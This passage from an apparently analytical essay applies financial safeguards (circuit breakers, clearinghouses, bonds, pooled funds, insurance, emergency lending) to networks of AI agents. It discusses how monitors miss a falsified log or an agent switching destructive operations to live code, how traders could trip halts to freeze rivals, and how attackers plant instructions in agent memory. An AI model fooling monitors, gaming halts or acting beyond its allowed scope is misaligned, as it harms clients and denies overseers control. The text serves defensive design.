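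Restarting is harder for agents than for an exchange. Tomašev and colleagues would resume full operation once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. They note that stopping a task means tracking every part the agent has passed to others. In the earlier example, stopping the agent that took the user's request would leave the fifth agent running, and it would still have her list of investments. An agent that stops halfway through booking a trip may have paid for the flight but not the hotel, and may pay for the flight again when it restarts.

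The halt can also hide the evidence needed to decide whether to end it. Transactions between agents fall to zero during a pause, so the signal that tripped the breaker looks normal whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. In their work on monitoring, Nagaraj and Lee suggest watching what agents attempt as well as what they achieve. An operator could keep accepting requests from halted agents without carrying them out. If the agents are still trying to send a million messages a minute, it is too early to restart. CME similarly accepted orders during the five-second pause.

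### A breaker that needs only a total

Several companies could run a shared breaker without showing one another their customers' data. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates one for AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents trade 20 large US shares, using price movements from 1990 to 2022, and manage 5 percent of the market. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30 percent halve their exposure after a client loses 15 percent. Each rule makes sense for the individual client, but the agents end up selling together.

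Kohli's breaker slows the agents without stopping them. Once their combined trading passes 20 percent of a normal day's volume, it limits them to 10 percent. Kohli measures the market fall that the agents cause in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. The breaker reduced this fall by 35 percent and acted on about 15 percent of days. A version with the volume limits halved to 10 and 5 percent reduced the fall by 59 percent, but it acted on more than half of all days, so it was closer to a permanent limit than an emergency measure.

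The breaker worked best when other measures made it rarely necessary. Kohli also made the agents spread each trade over five days and gave them different thresholds for selling. With all three measures, the fall shrank by 63 percent and the breaker acted on only 0.7 percent of days. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without these measures and by about 2.5 with them, although the second figure is very uncertain. Designers in other fields could easily stagger their agents' actions too. If a thousand agents all retry a failed service after exactly 60 seconds, giving each a different waiting time might prevent the surge that a breaker would otherwise have to stop.

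To run the breaker, each platform adds up its own clients' trades. An encryption method then combines the platforms' sums, and a supervisor receives only the total, with random noise added to hide any single client's contribution. The total is enough to reveal herding because correlated trades don't cancel out, just as losses don't cancel out among agents that share a weakness. If each of 100 clients' daily trading is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 100 when they trade independently and 3,070 when the average correlation between two clients is 0.3.

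The noise needed to hide one client stays the same however many clients there are, so it matters less as the total grows. With 10 million clients, Kohli's breaker worked as well on the noisy total as on the exact one. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it reduced the fall by only 24 percent on the noisy total, compared with 41 percent on the exact total in the same runs. The noise also tripped the breaker on an extra 23 days in every 100.

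Traders can't evade this breaker with false identities, because a large sale adds the same number of dollars to the total whether it comes from one account or fifty. The design solves the privacy problem, but it still needs a central body to send the signal and platforms that report honestly and obey it. It also relies on trades having a common unit. A simple count of agents' messages would give a leaked medical record the same weight as a restaurant booking.

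Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, and no trader in the simulation tries to exploit the breaker. The results are therefore better evidence for the method of counting than for the size of the benefit.

### When a halt comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee calculate how fast monitors have to be when an agent starts to drift towards a limit. The expected time to detect the drift is

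delay = Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / D)

Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and D is the amount of evidence that each check adds. The 1/2 appears because the drift begins, on average, midway between two checks. In the paper's example, software checks a trading agent every 0.1 seconds, α is 0.001 and D is 0.2, so detection takes about 3.5 seconds. The agent's borrowing would take 20 seconds to reach its limit, which leaves time to stop the agent. If the software checks only every 30 seconds, the same formula gives a detection time of more than 17 minutes.

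Under the formula, reducing false alarms also lengthens the delay. Making α a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the delay in the first case, to 7 seconds. That is acceptable if the limit is 20 seconds away, but not if it is five seconds away.

Adding monitors helps only if they use different information. Five monitors that read the same activity log all fail if someone falsifies the log. And if every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations but none records their targets, none will detect the agent switching from a scratch copy to the live code as long as the rate of those operations stays the same.

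For harm that someone can still reverse, then, a fast enough halt can work. For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee reach a much bleaker result. They give the chance of at least one irreversible event as

1 − e^(−ΛT)

where Λ is the rate of such events and T is how long the agent runs. If the rate is one per 100 months, the chance over a year is about 11 percent. Nothing about monitoring appears in the formula. On this account the chance stays at 11 percent however many monitors the owner adds and however quickly they react, and only removing the dangerous action from the agent's reach can lower it.

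This follows from assuming that the event is instantaneous and that nothing anyone does while the agent is running affects the event's rate. The paper's simulation can't test this assumption because it relies on it. Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption by arguing that monitors learn of an instantaneous event only when it happens. That is right for an event that comes without warning, but many events have warning signs. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent and has a 10 percent chance each minute of getting it to leak a client's data. If a monitor notices the takeover and stops the agent after two minutes, the chance of a leak is 19 percent. If nobody stops it for an hour, a leak is almost certain.

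A circuit breaker can also protect people whose agents haven't failed yet. Suppose a faulty update causes each of 1,000 agents to leak its client's data after an hour on average. The first leak will come after about four seconds, too soon for almost any halt to prevent it. But if someone stops all the agents after five minutes, only about 80 will have leaked data. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion holds if even one leak would be a catastrophe, as it might be with the design of a pathogen, but a halt can still be very useful when the aim is to limit the number of victims.

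They also accept that the result no longer holds if the action takes time to become final, as when a payment must wait a day. They class such a delay as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. The label matters less than the fact that the delay and the halt depend on each other, since a day's delay prevents nothing if nobody is watching for payments that should be stopped.

### Gaming, dependence and a human fallback

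Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. The worry is that AI traders would exploit the halting rules, which they could do by triggering a halt on purpose to freeze out rivals, or by taking positions in advance to profit from the auction that restarts trading. A seller on a platform for agents could similarly flood it with messages just before a competitor's offer expired, tripping the breaker so that the competitor couldn't close the deal.

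A kill switch for all AI trading could do more damage than the fault it was meant to stop. Many traders protect one position with another, and a sudden stop could leave them holding only one of the two. Automated market makers also supply most of the offers to buy and sell, so without them other traders would have few people to trade with. Brunnermeier thinks that once an economy depends on AI trading, the switch may become an illusion, because using it would do too much harm. He compares this to what happens when people stop using cash. Cash machines and the vans that supply them disappear, and they can't return overnight when electronic payments fail.

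Brunnermeier's remedy is to keep a separate market, closed to AI traders, for slow, simple orders. If AI trading went wrong, regulators could switch it off and let essential business move to the human market. The drawback is that splitting traders between two markets would leave fewer buyers and sellers in each in normal times. But people would keep practising a skill they might need in an emergency.

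Keeping AI out of the human market would be difficult. Some agents already visit websites disguised as ordinary browsers, and a human trader can type in whatever an AI recommends. The slow market might also be too small to take over when needed. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange slowed in 2010 while faster venues stayed open, and if the regulators' early hypothesis was right, this did not help. A human market would probably have to be the only one open during the emergency, and large enough to handle the trading.

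The idea may be easier to apply outside finance. A hotel that takes bookings from agents can keep a telephone line, and a pharmacy can keep staff who know how to order medicines without an agent. A company can test these fallbacks by switching its agents off for an afternoon. If it has dismissed the staff, it will learn that its kill switch is unusable before it has to rely on it.

Breeden is more open to market-wide halts. She worries that AI agents could amplify a crisis by responding in the same way to the same event, and that checking each firm's models separately doesn't show whether anyone can contain what they do together. She raises the possibility of guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central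 bank on simulations of what makes agents herd, and Breeden suggests this work could also explore such guardrails.

Breeden proposes investigating this, so her disagreement with Brunnermeier is narrower than it may seem. She also cites evidence that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. If so, firms have not yet developed the dependence that would make a kill switch unusable, and now is the best time to design one and decide what would replace the agents while they are switched off. A falling market takes minutes or hours and gives some warning, so Nagaraj and Lee's result is not a reason to avoid trying. The result does mean that a market-wide halt should not be the only protection against a single trade large enough to ruin a firm.

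### Where a halt could act

A company can halt its own agents with the tools it already has. It can choose signals that suit the work, such as the number of records deleted in an hour, and stop all its agents at the gateway they act through. Its staff know which tasks are essential, and they can rehearse a shutdown and check for half-finished tasks before restarting. As with access checks, though, the company would be policing itself, and it can't see trouble building up among other companies' agents.

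A platform can see that trouble if it happens on the platform, because it can observe traffic between agents with different owners. It can also pause all of that traffic, as Berachain's validators did with their blockchain. The European evidence suggests that pausing works best when one venue dominates. A small platform that pauses alone may only send its customers elsewhere. Competing platforms could agree in advance to pause the same kind of activity together, as US exchanges have done for individual shares since 2010, but they would need a common definition of that activity. This would be harder than identifying a share, which has the same symbol on every exchange, because a request to analyse a company can take many forms.

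Halting a model would make sense when the model itself is faulty, for example after a bad update. In Kohli's simulation, the market fell by 1.05 percent when false information reached only the dominant provider's agents, which made up about 80 percent of the total. It fell by 0.19 percent when the same shock hit one of ten equal providers. The provider could stop the agents that run on its own servers, though not downloaded copies. But a model with 80 percent of users is also the one society would find hardest to do without for a day. A halt would be more practical if the provider kept the previous version ready, so that agents could switch to it within minutes. Brunnermeier recommends keeping such switches possible and having banks rehearse the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model in their stress tests.

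No one can halt agents everywhere, because an open ecosystem has no shared signal and no single point through which all activity passes. A pause on everything would also stop the agents that are repairing the damage. The closest practical substitute may be a pause on payments that agents start, which the large card networks could apply to the agents they recognise while people continue to pay for things themselves. This would stop a runaway buying spree within minutes, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending out private data without making a payment.

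## Clearinghouses, margin and shared losses

A halt stops new business, but participants still owe one another what they agreed to before it. If one can't deliver, others who were counting on it may fail to meet their own obligations. Clearinghouses are good at stopping this in finance, partly because nearly everything traders owe one another can be settled in money.

### When debts cancel

Suppose firm A owes firm B $100, B owes C $100, and C owes A $100. The debts add up to $300. If A goes broke, B may be unable to pay C, while C still has to pay $100 to A's creditors.

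A clearinghouse breaks this chain through novation, which replaces each contract with two. A's debt to B becomes a debt from A to the clearinghouse and another from the clearinghouse to B. Once it has done this with all three contracts, each firm owes the clearinghouse $100 and is owed $100 in return. Subtracting one from the other, which is called netting, leaves zero, so nobody has to pay anything and B and C lose nothing when A fails.

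Two firms that owe each other money can also net their debts directly, but no two of these firms do, so someone has to see all three debts at once. Across the world's privately negotiated derivatives, netting with partners and clearinghouses removes most of the exposure. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), from the trade association for these markets, puts the market value of the contracts at $22.8 trillion at the end of 2025 and the exposure left after netting at $3.4 trillion.

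Now suppose A, B and C are AI agents. A owes B a dataset, B owes C a code review, and C owes A a week of computing time. A clearinghouse standing between them would be owed all three items and would owe each one to another agent. Nothing cancels, because B can't use its own code review in place of a dataset. The clearinghouse could value each item at $100 and declare everyone even, but then A would have no computing time, B no dataset and C no review. Netting worked in the first example because the firms wanted only money.

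If A disappears, the clearinghouse also has to find the dataset for B somewhere else. It could probably replace the computing time within minutes, but it may be unable to replace a dataset that only A had.

Agents' fees are easier to clear. Gong describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent and an analysis from a third, and pays a fourth party to carry out a trade. If they all charge in dollars, a platform could add up what each owes and is owed at the end of the day and settle only the difference. This would reduce the cash that agents need and the damage when one of them can't pay. It would not protect anyone against bad work, because the harm from bad work has no common unit.

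### Derivatives before and after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurance group AIG sold enormous numbers of credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults or a security loses value. Many covered securities built from risky mortgages. No clearinghouse stood between AIG and its customers. The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded that AIG failed mainly because it had sold this protection without posting initial collateral, setting aside reserves or hedging. When the housing bubble burst, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, and the government rescued it because it feared that AIG's trading partners would fail too.

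Nobody knew who would lose money if a large firm failed. The commission found that the panic was worse because major institutions had millions of derivatives contracts with each other that nobody else could see. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to get information about its derivatives. When AI agents hire other agents, the chain is hidden from outsiders in much the same way.

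Some of Lehman's contracts did go through a clearinghouse. According to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008), the London clearinghouse took over 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, which exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, when the bank failed on 15 September. The interest payments were calculated on a total of $9 trillion, though the amounts at risk were far smaller. Traders on loan from other member banks helped hedge the positions, and the members then bid for them in auctions that ended on 3 October. Lehman's margin covered the losses, so the other members' default fund wasn't needed.

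The contrast with AIG is a strong argument for clearing, but it makes clearing look somewhat better than it is. Lehman's interest rate swaps were fairly standard contracts, and LCH.Clearnet had plenty of banks able to value and buy them. The protection that AIG sold was harder to value. According to the commission's conclusions, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2011), poor information about prices worsened AIG's disputes with Goldman Sachs over how much collateral it owed. A clearinghouse would have had to settle the same question before it could demand margin. Most work by agents is also hard to value, which makes it more like AIG's contracts than Lehman's swaps.

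The governments of the G20 then agreed to require central clearing for standardised derivatives, and the United States did so through the Dodd-Frank Act. Pirrong, of the University of Houston, writes that this policy rested partly on the belief that clearinghouses would net more debts and insist on rigorous margin. ISDA's figures show that by the end of 2025 clearinghouses were a party to 78.8 percent of outstanding interest rate derivatives and 70.2 percent of credit default swaps, measured by the sums on which payments are based.

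These percentages overstate the change because novation turns one contract into two. If traders clear 65 of 100 equal trades, they end up with 130 cleared contracts and 35 uncleared ones, so 79 percent of the contracts are cleared. Correcting for this, ISDA calculates minimum clearing rates of 64.9 and 54 percent.

Governments left specialised contracts outside the mandate, but firms have come to use margin on those too. Leading firms held $524.7 billion of initial margin on uncleared derivatives at the end of 2025. Two firms can therefore demand margin from each other without a clearinghouse, as long as they can agree on what the contract is worth.

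### A power trader's default

A clearinghouse moves the job of judging risk to one institution, which can misjudge it. Einar Aas, a Norwegian power trader, had a large position at Nasdaq Clearing that would lose money if the gap between German and Nordic electricity prices widened. On 10 September 2018, the gap widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018).

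Aas had met every margin call the week before, but couldn't fully meet the one that followed this jump. Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning. It invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for his positions in a closed auction, hoping to avoid the extreme price movements that an open-market sale might cause. *Deconstructing default*, published by the futures industry association FIA, puts the remaining loss at €114 million. The clearinghouse paid the first €7 million, and the other members' contributions to the default fund covered €107 million.

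Each of those members had to replace about 68 percent of its contribution within days. All of them did, and the market stayed open throughout. But the timing was fortunate, because the default fund had held only €74 million in March, which would not have covered the loss (Reuters, *High stakes*, 2018). Nasdaq increased it to €133 million in June and to €166 million on 1 September, ten days before the default.

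Other safeguards had given little warning. Norway's regulator confirmed that Aas had not exceeded the position limits, and his portfolio accounted for less than 5 percent of the initial margin in Nasdaq's commodity service. That percentage was a poor guide to the risk because it came from the same model that had underestimated how much the price could change.

Nasdaq Clearing also had less to lose than its members. It had committed 70 million kronor, about €7 million, to absorb losses before their money was used. Another 200 million kronor would have been used only after the members' commodity fund ran out. *Nasdaq whacked with $36 million fine over Aas default* reported that Sweden's regulator later fined the clearinghouse 300 million kronor for failures in supervising Aas and setting his margin. The fine was more than four times the 70 million kronor.

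An operator of a clearinghouse for agents should probably have more of its own money at risk, since its rules would be harder to check. Nasdaq had seven years of daily prices for the relevant market and still set the margin too low. An operator setting margin for a new kind of agent might have no comparable losses to look at.

### When separate clearing makes things worse

Clearing only some of what firms owe one another can increase risk. Suppose A owes B $100 on oil contracts and B owes A $100 on interest rate contracts. They can cancel these debts against each other. If a clearinghouse takes over only the oil contracts, A owes $100 to the clearinghouse instead of B, so it can no longer offset the $100 that B owes it. If B fails, A can lose the whole $100.

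Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the benefit of clearing one class of contract exceeds this cost. Suppose there are N firms and K equally risky classes of contract. Each pair of firms has a balance in each class, equally likely to favour either firm, and all these balances vary independently. A firm's average exposure to a partner is proportional to the standard deviation of their combined balance, which grows with the square root of the number of classes they net together. With N − 1 partners and direct netting, its total exposure is therefore proportional to

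(N − 1)√K

When a clearinghouse takes one class, the firm nets only K − 1 classes with each partner. But the clearinghouse combines its N − 1 balances in the remaining class into one, so the total becomes

(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1)

The second total is smaller only if

K < N² / (4(N − 1))

With two classes, six firms aren't enough, because the right-hand side is 1.8. With seven, it is about 2.04, so clearing just starts to help. Ten classes require at least 39 firms. In general, the minimum is 4K − 1 firms, or almost four per class.

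Real trading is less even than the model assumes. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the model to other network structures and finds that clearing one class raises both average exposure and its variability when a few dealers trade many classes. In some intermediate cases, exposure is higher on average but varies less, which a cautious firm might accept. These results concern netting, so a clearinghouse may still be worthwhile for its margin and shared fund even if it makes netting less effective.

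Even an ecosystem with thousands of agents may not pass Duffie and Zhu's test, because many of them may only sell one service. An agent that only sells translations has fees to collect and few debts to set against them. Netting would most help companies whose agents both buy and sell on a large scale.

Those companies would lose much of the benefit if every platform cleared its own dealings. Suppose a company owes $1 million on one platform and is owed the same amount on another. A joint clearinghouse would cancel the two amounts, and the company would pay nothing. With separate clearinghouses, it would still owe $1 million on one platform and might not collect the $1 million due on the other. Duffie and Zhu found that separate clearinghouses for different classes of derivatives always produce more exposure than a single one. Under their assumption that balances are equal and independent,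 ten platforms that cleared separately would leave the same firms with √10, or about 3.2, times as much exposure as joint clearing.

Small platforms would therefore do better to share a clearing service for fees than to build their own. A shared service would have much more information about who owes whom, but if it failed, every platform would be affected at once. Platforms that can't agree on one could at least let large customers net their debts directly under a standard contract.

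### Escrow and forfeitable bonds

None of this covers the losses from a bad analysis or a leaked client list. Holding the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers, as the smart contract did with the coding agent's $50, at least protects the fee. The deposit is easy to set because it equals the price. Many buyers can claim their money back on the same day without exhausting a common fund, since each buyer's payment is already in escrow.

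Escrow ties up cash, though. The three firms in the ring needed no money after netting, but if each had put its $100 in escrow, $300 would have been locked up. Someone also has to judge any work that tests can't check, and a thousand disputes on one day could delay every payment.

A bond can cover more than the fee. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit one in escrow before it accepts a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, a smart contract would automatically send the bond to the person harmed or to an insurance pool.

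Unlike margin, the bond pays out only after a finding of fault. Aas lost his margin because power prices had moved, and nobody had to prove that he had been careless. If the filings agent in the earlier example misread a table, the overseer would have to decide whether a careful agent would have read it correctly. If the mistake was honest and no reasonable check would have caught it, the user would get nothing, however large the bond.

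Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply AI judges and test their performance strictly, because someone might manipulate a judge. When bonds are large, even a very good judge can be costly for an honest agent. Suppose the agent earns $50 per task, posts a $10,000 bond, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each task of losing the bond through a wrong verdict. Its expected loss is $10 per task, a fifth of its income. Some honest agents would raise their prices or refuse the work. A right of appeal would help, but someone would have to hear the appeal and hold the money until it was decided.

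The right size for a bond depends on its purpose. If an agent saves $40 by skipping a safety check and is caught one time in ten, a bond of slightly more than $400 should deter it, by the same arithmetic as for the warrants in Lei and colleagues' market. But that bond would cover little of a client's $20,000 loss, and a bond large enough to compensate the client might keep most agents out of the market.

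Without a history of losses, even the client's risk is hard to estimate. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of such a record. The record therefore doesn't rule out an expected loss of $3,000 per task if a failure costs $1 million. It also becomes less informative when the owner changes the underlying model. An operator could require large bonds at first and reduce them as evidence accumulates, but this favours established agents and owners with cash.

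Bonds are weakest when one fault harms many clients. If an agent has posted $10,000 in total and a faulty update makes it leak the data of 200 clients, each client gets $50. A clearinghouse avoids this by raising a trader's margin as her positions grow. A platform could likewise require a separate deposit for every open task, but it wouldn't see the tasks the agent had accepted elsewhere. Bonds work best when the number of tasks is limited, the maximum loss is modest, and someone can check the result.

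### Pooled funds

Pooling makes large claims affordable as long as few members fail at once. Suppose 1,000 owners, each with one agent, pay $1,000 apiece into a fund, and each agent has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $20,000 loss. The fund holds $1 million, and expected claims are $200,000 a year. If 300 of the agents share a model and a bad update makes all of them fail, the claims come to $6 million, and victims receive about 17 cents on the dollar. Paying them in full would take more than $7,000 extra from each of the other 700 owners.

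Nasdaq's members refilled their fund because they had contracts with the clearinghouse and wanted to stay in the market. An owner known only by a cryptographic key can leave instead of paying. A pool for agents therefore needs either verified members who must pay more when it runs short, or enough money collected in advance to cover a bad year's losses. If its main income is forfeited bonds, as one version of the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues might imply, it will start nearly empty and depend on misconduct to grow.

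The operator also has to decide which claims to pay and how much each owner should contribute. If everyone pays the same, owners of careful agents subsidise owners of careless ones and have a reason to leave. Charging by risk avoids this, but it makes the pool an insurer, and the operator then has to estimate the risk.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Most of the insurance that covers agents comes from ordinary policies, often by accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, estimates that as of March more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning that it came from policies written for other risks, such as cyberattacks or professional mistakes, that neither mention agents nor exclude them. Insurers haven't charged for this risk and often don't know how much of it they have. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance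 market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers spent much of 2026 trying to remove silent cover. In January, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, which cover businesses when their activities injure other people or damage property. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

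The wording defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. This would include practically every agent built on a language model. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents, quotes a presenter's warning that the language could create "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

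Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's commentary from April, describes the ISO exclusion as optional and notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruptions involving AI. It also reports that Berkley, an insurer, had introduced its own "absolute" AI exclusion. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers had moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. In July, Insurance Journal (2026) described a boom in filings to use such exclusions. One specialist it quoted expected rapid adoption but said it was too early to know how broad each insurer's exclusions would be or which policies would contain them. These reports show that insurers were preparing to withdraw cover in 2026, but not how many customers had lost it.

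Policies that explicitly cover agents also exist, though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes them as early and inconsistent. It argues that coverage limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on policy terms and test agents before covering them. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several contributors work for insurers or brokers, so they have reasons to want this market to grow. The paper also cites a survey in which more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

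Insurance has one clear advantage over bonds because the legal system already decides who is liable. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. Liability insurers can pay after such a ruling, or settle beforehand because they expect one. The process is slow, but neither side has to trust an AI overseer. However, someone has to name a defendant, and the user whose investments leaked through a chain of five agents might not be able to.

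*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes setting prices without a loss history by using agents' scores on realistic tests and attacks, adjusted for their safeguards and the sector they work in. This is more promising than waiting for years of claims, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to current agents. But tests measure how often an agent makes mistakes better than how much those mistakes will cost. For example, an agent that rarely makes mistakes but has access to a hospital's records may be a worse risk than an error-prone one that books restaurants.

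The same source attributes more than 80 percent of deployments to three model providers, so a single defect could produce thousands of claims at once. It advises insurers to exclude losses that they currently can't insure, such as those from failures at a model provider. This is sensible for insurers because it keeps them from repeating with agents what AIG did when it sold protection against securities that could all lose value together, without the reserves to pay. But it leaves customers without cover for the event most likely to affect everyone.

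The exclusion also creates a new argument over fault. If an agent deletes a customer's database after a model update, the insurer may blame the model, while the provider may blame the instructions or permissions the customer gave the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that insurers can't enforce such exclusions without logs good enough to reconstruct what happened. When agents with different owners share the work, those logs may belong to companies that have no contract with the insurer.

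Insurers could cover some shared failures if they limited the total payout, charged for the extra risk and passed part of that risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private markets could bear a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them, and that governments would provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

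## Lenders of last resort and recovery after failure

A government can pay for a disaster months afterwards, but a bank in a panic may need cash the same afternoon. The classic advice comes from *Lombard Street* (1873) by Walter Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*. He argued that in a panic the central bank should lend freely, at a high rate of interest, to anyone with good collateral.

### How the rule works

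Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash, plus loans that will be worth $95 million if it waits for the borrowers to repay, so it is solvent by $5 million. Then a false rumour leads depositors to withdraw $30 million in a day. The bank pays out its cash and needs another $20 million. If a quick sale of loans brings only 70% of that value, it has to sell about $28.6 million of them. That leaves it with $66.4 million of loans against $70 million of deposits. It is now insolvent, so the depositors who believed the rumour were right to withdraw their money.

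If the central bank lends the $20 million against the bank's loans, the bank doesn't have to sell anything. It still has $95 million of loans and owes $90 million, so it is as sound as before, apart from the interest, which at 6 percent a year is $100,000 a month. A sound bank can afford that but has no reason to borrow for longer than it needs to. Once depositors see that the bank can pay everyone, they have less reason to withdraw.

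The same emergency loan would have hurt the remaining depositors if the bank's own loans had been worth only $85 million. The bank would have been $5 million short before the rumour started, and closing it then would have given every depositor 95 cents on the dollar. With the emergency loan, the first $30 million of withdrawals is paid in full and the central bank has first claim on $20 million of what is left. The remaining depositors share $65 million and get about 93 cents on the dollar. With good collateral, the central bank gets all its money back whether or not the bank is solvent, so the collateral doesn't prove that the bank is sound.

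In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion in two weeks from US prime money market funds for institutions, roughly 30 percent of the funds' assets. These funds make short-term loans to companies and banks but let investors withdraw their money on any day. On 23 March the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so they could buy the funds' assets. It lent more than $50 billion within about two weeks, the withdrawals subsided, and the borrowers later repaid in full. It also bought about $1 trillion of government bonds in a month, because even those had become hard to sell. Its total assets grew from about $4.3 trillion in mid-March to about $7.2 trillion in June, which no private lender could have matched.

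This was a generous version of Bagehot's rule. Interest rates were low, and the US Treasury promised to absorb up to $10 billion of losses on the loans for the funds' assets. Several other emergency measures began in the same week, so it is hard to tell how much each calmed investors.

### What agents would run short of

The rescue worked because everyone was short of the same thing, cash; the Federal Reserve could create as much of it as they needed; and the panic lasted long enough for officials to decide which assets were good. Failures among AI agents seldom meet all three conditions.

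Computing capacity comes closest to cash, because one server can usually do another's work. Suppose three equal providers each use 80 percent of their capacity and one of them fails. The other two have room for only half of its work. With ten such providers, the other nine would have more than twice the room they needed. In general, N equal providers can absorb the loss of one if none of them uses more than

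(N − 1) / N

of its capacity, which is 67 percent for three providers and 90 percent for ten. A government could keep a reserve to fill the gap, but it can't create computer chips the way a central bank creates dollars. If the reserve ran out, someone would have to decide that hospitals' agents come before shoppers'.

Substitute services can also help. If the agent that reads company filings disappears, the user can hire another, because the filings are public.

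When fear causes a bank to fail, a loan can make the fear groundless. But no authority can supply trust in a compromised model, because a hidden flaw remains even when users are calm. A government could promise to pay for the damage, but that would only encourage people to keep using a dangerous model. Authorities also cannot recall data once it has leaked.

A false rumour about a sound model is a partial exception, because a trusted laboratory could test the model and report that it works. Even then, the comparison with a bank run is loose, because selling loans in a hurry weakens a bank, but a model doesn't get worse when its users leave. The problem would be that rivals might not have the capacity to serve everyone who switched at once, so spare capacity would help with this kind of panic too.

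Time is the hardest condition to meet. The run on the money market funds took two weeks, while agents that share a faulty tool can do damage in minutes. Finding out whether the fault lies in the model, the tool or the owner's instructions may take days. Central banks reduce this problem by valuing collateral before a crisis, so they can lend against it at once. An owner can similarly choose a backup model in advance, test it on the actual work and set its permissions. The owner has to repeat the test whenever the backup model changes, but testing is much easier before an outage than during one.

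### When many firms fail at once

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The affected firms had plenty of money, and lending them more would not have repaired their computers.

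Breeden thinks authorities should now assume that disruption at many firms at once is more likely, test for it beforehand, and agree with the industry on how to respond. When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance gives customers access to their money, and the largest banks have debt that can absorb losses while they keep operating. Breeden asks whether core systems need similar protection against cyber failures, and suggests three possibilities.

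Another institution could take over the failed one's basic functions. The precedent is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022 and keeps a shared network of bank branches working through power cuts. Similarly, a rival's model could take over an agent's routine work if it could read that agent's instructions and records. The parties would have to decide beforehand which functions are basic. For example, a pharmacy needs its agent to reorder medicines during an outage, but can do without its marketing. The stand-in may also need a copy of the client's private data, which increases the risk of a leak. The client could reduce that risk by withholding the data until the stand-in starts work.

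Key firms could instead keep a completely separate system to fail over to. Suppose the main system and its backup each fail on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If half of the main system's failures come from a model that the backup also uses, both are down on at least one day in 200, which is 50 times as often. A backup that ran the same CrowdStrike software would not have helped in the July 2024 outage. Real separation is expensive because the firm has to pay for, test and update two different systems, one of which is idle on most days.

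Breeden also suggests that firms should be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. This helps when an attacker may still be hiding in the old system. To rebuild an agent, the firm would reinstall the software from a trusted copy, issue new passwords and restore the agent's memory. The memory is the difficult part. If an attacker planted instructions there in March and the firm restores a copy from April, the agent will still have those instructions. A copy from February would be clean but would lack any record of the agent's work since then.

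Releasing updates in stages can catch faults early, but it is a better rule for new features than for urgent repairs. CrowdStrike could have sent its update to a few thousand machines first and noticed the crashes. But Breeden warns that attackers can study a security patch to find the weakness it repairs, so the machines that receive it last are exposed for longest. AI is now uncovering many such weaknesses, which puts pressure on firms to install patches everywhere at once.

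Sometimes the backup has to be a different technology. Brunnermeier points out that during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, card payments failed and only cash worked. Several central banks keep emergency supplies of cash for such cases. Brunnermeier argues that this kind of backup often falls to the public sector. The same may be true of a fallback for agents, since a private company earns little from equipment that stands idle until a disaster.

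### Rules for critical suppliers

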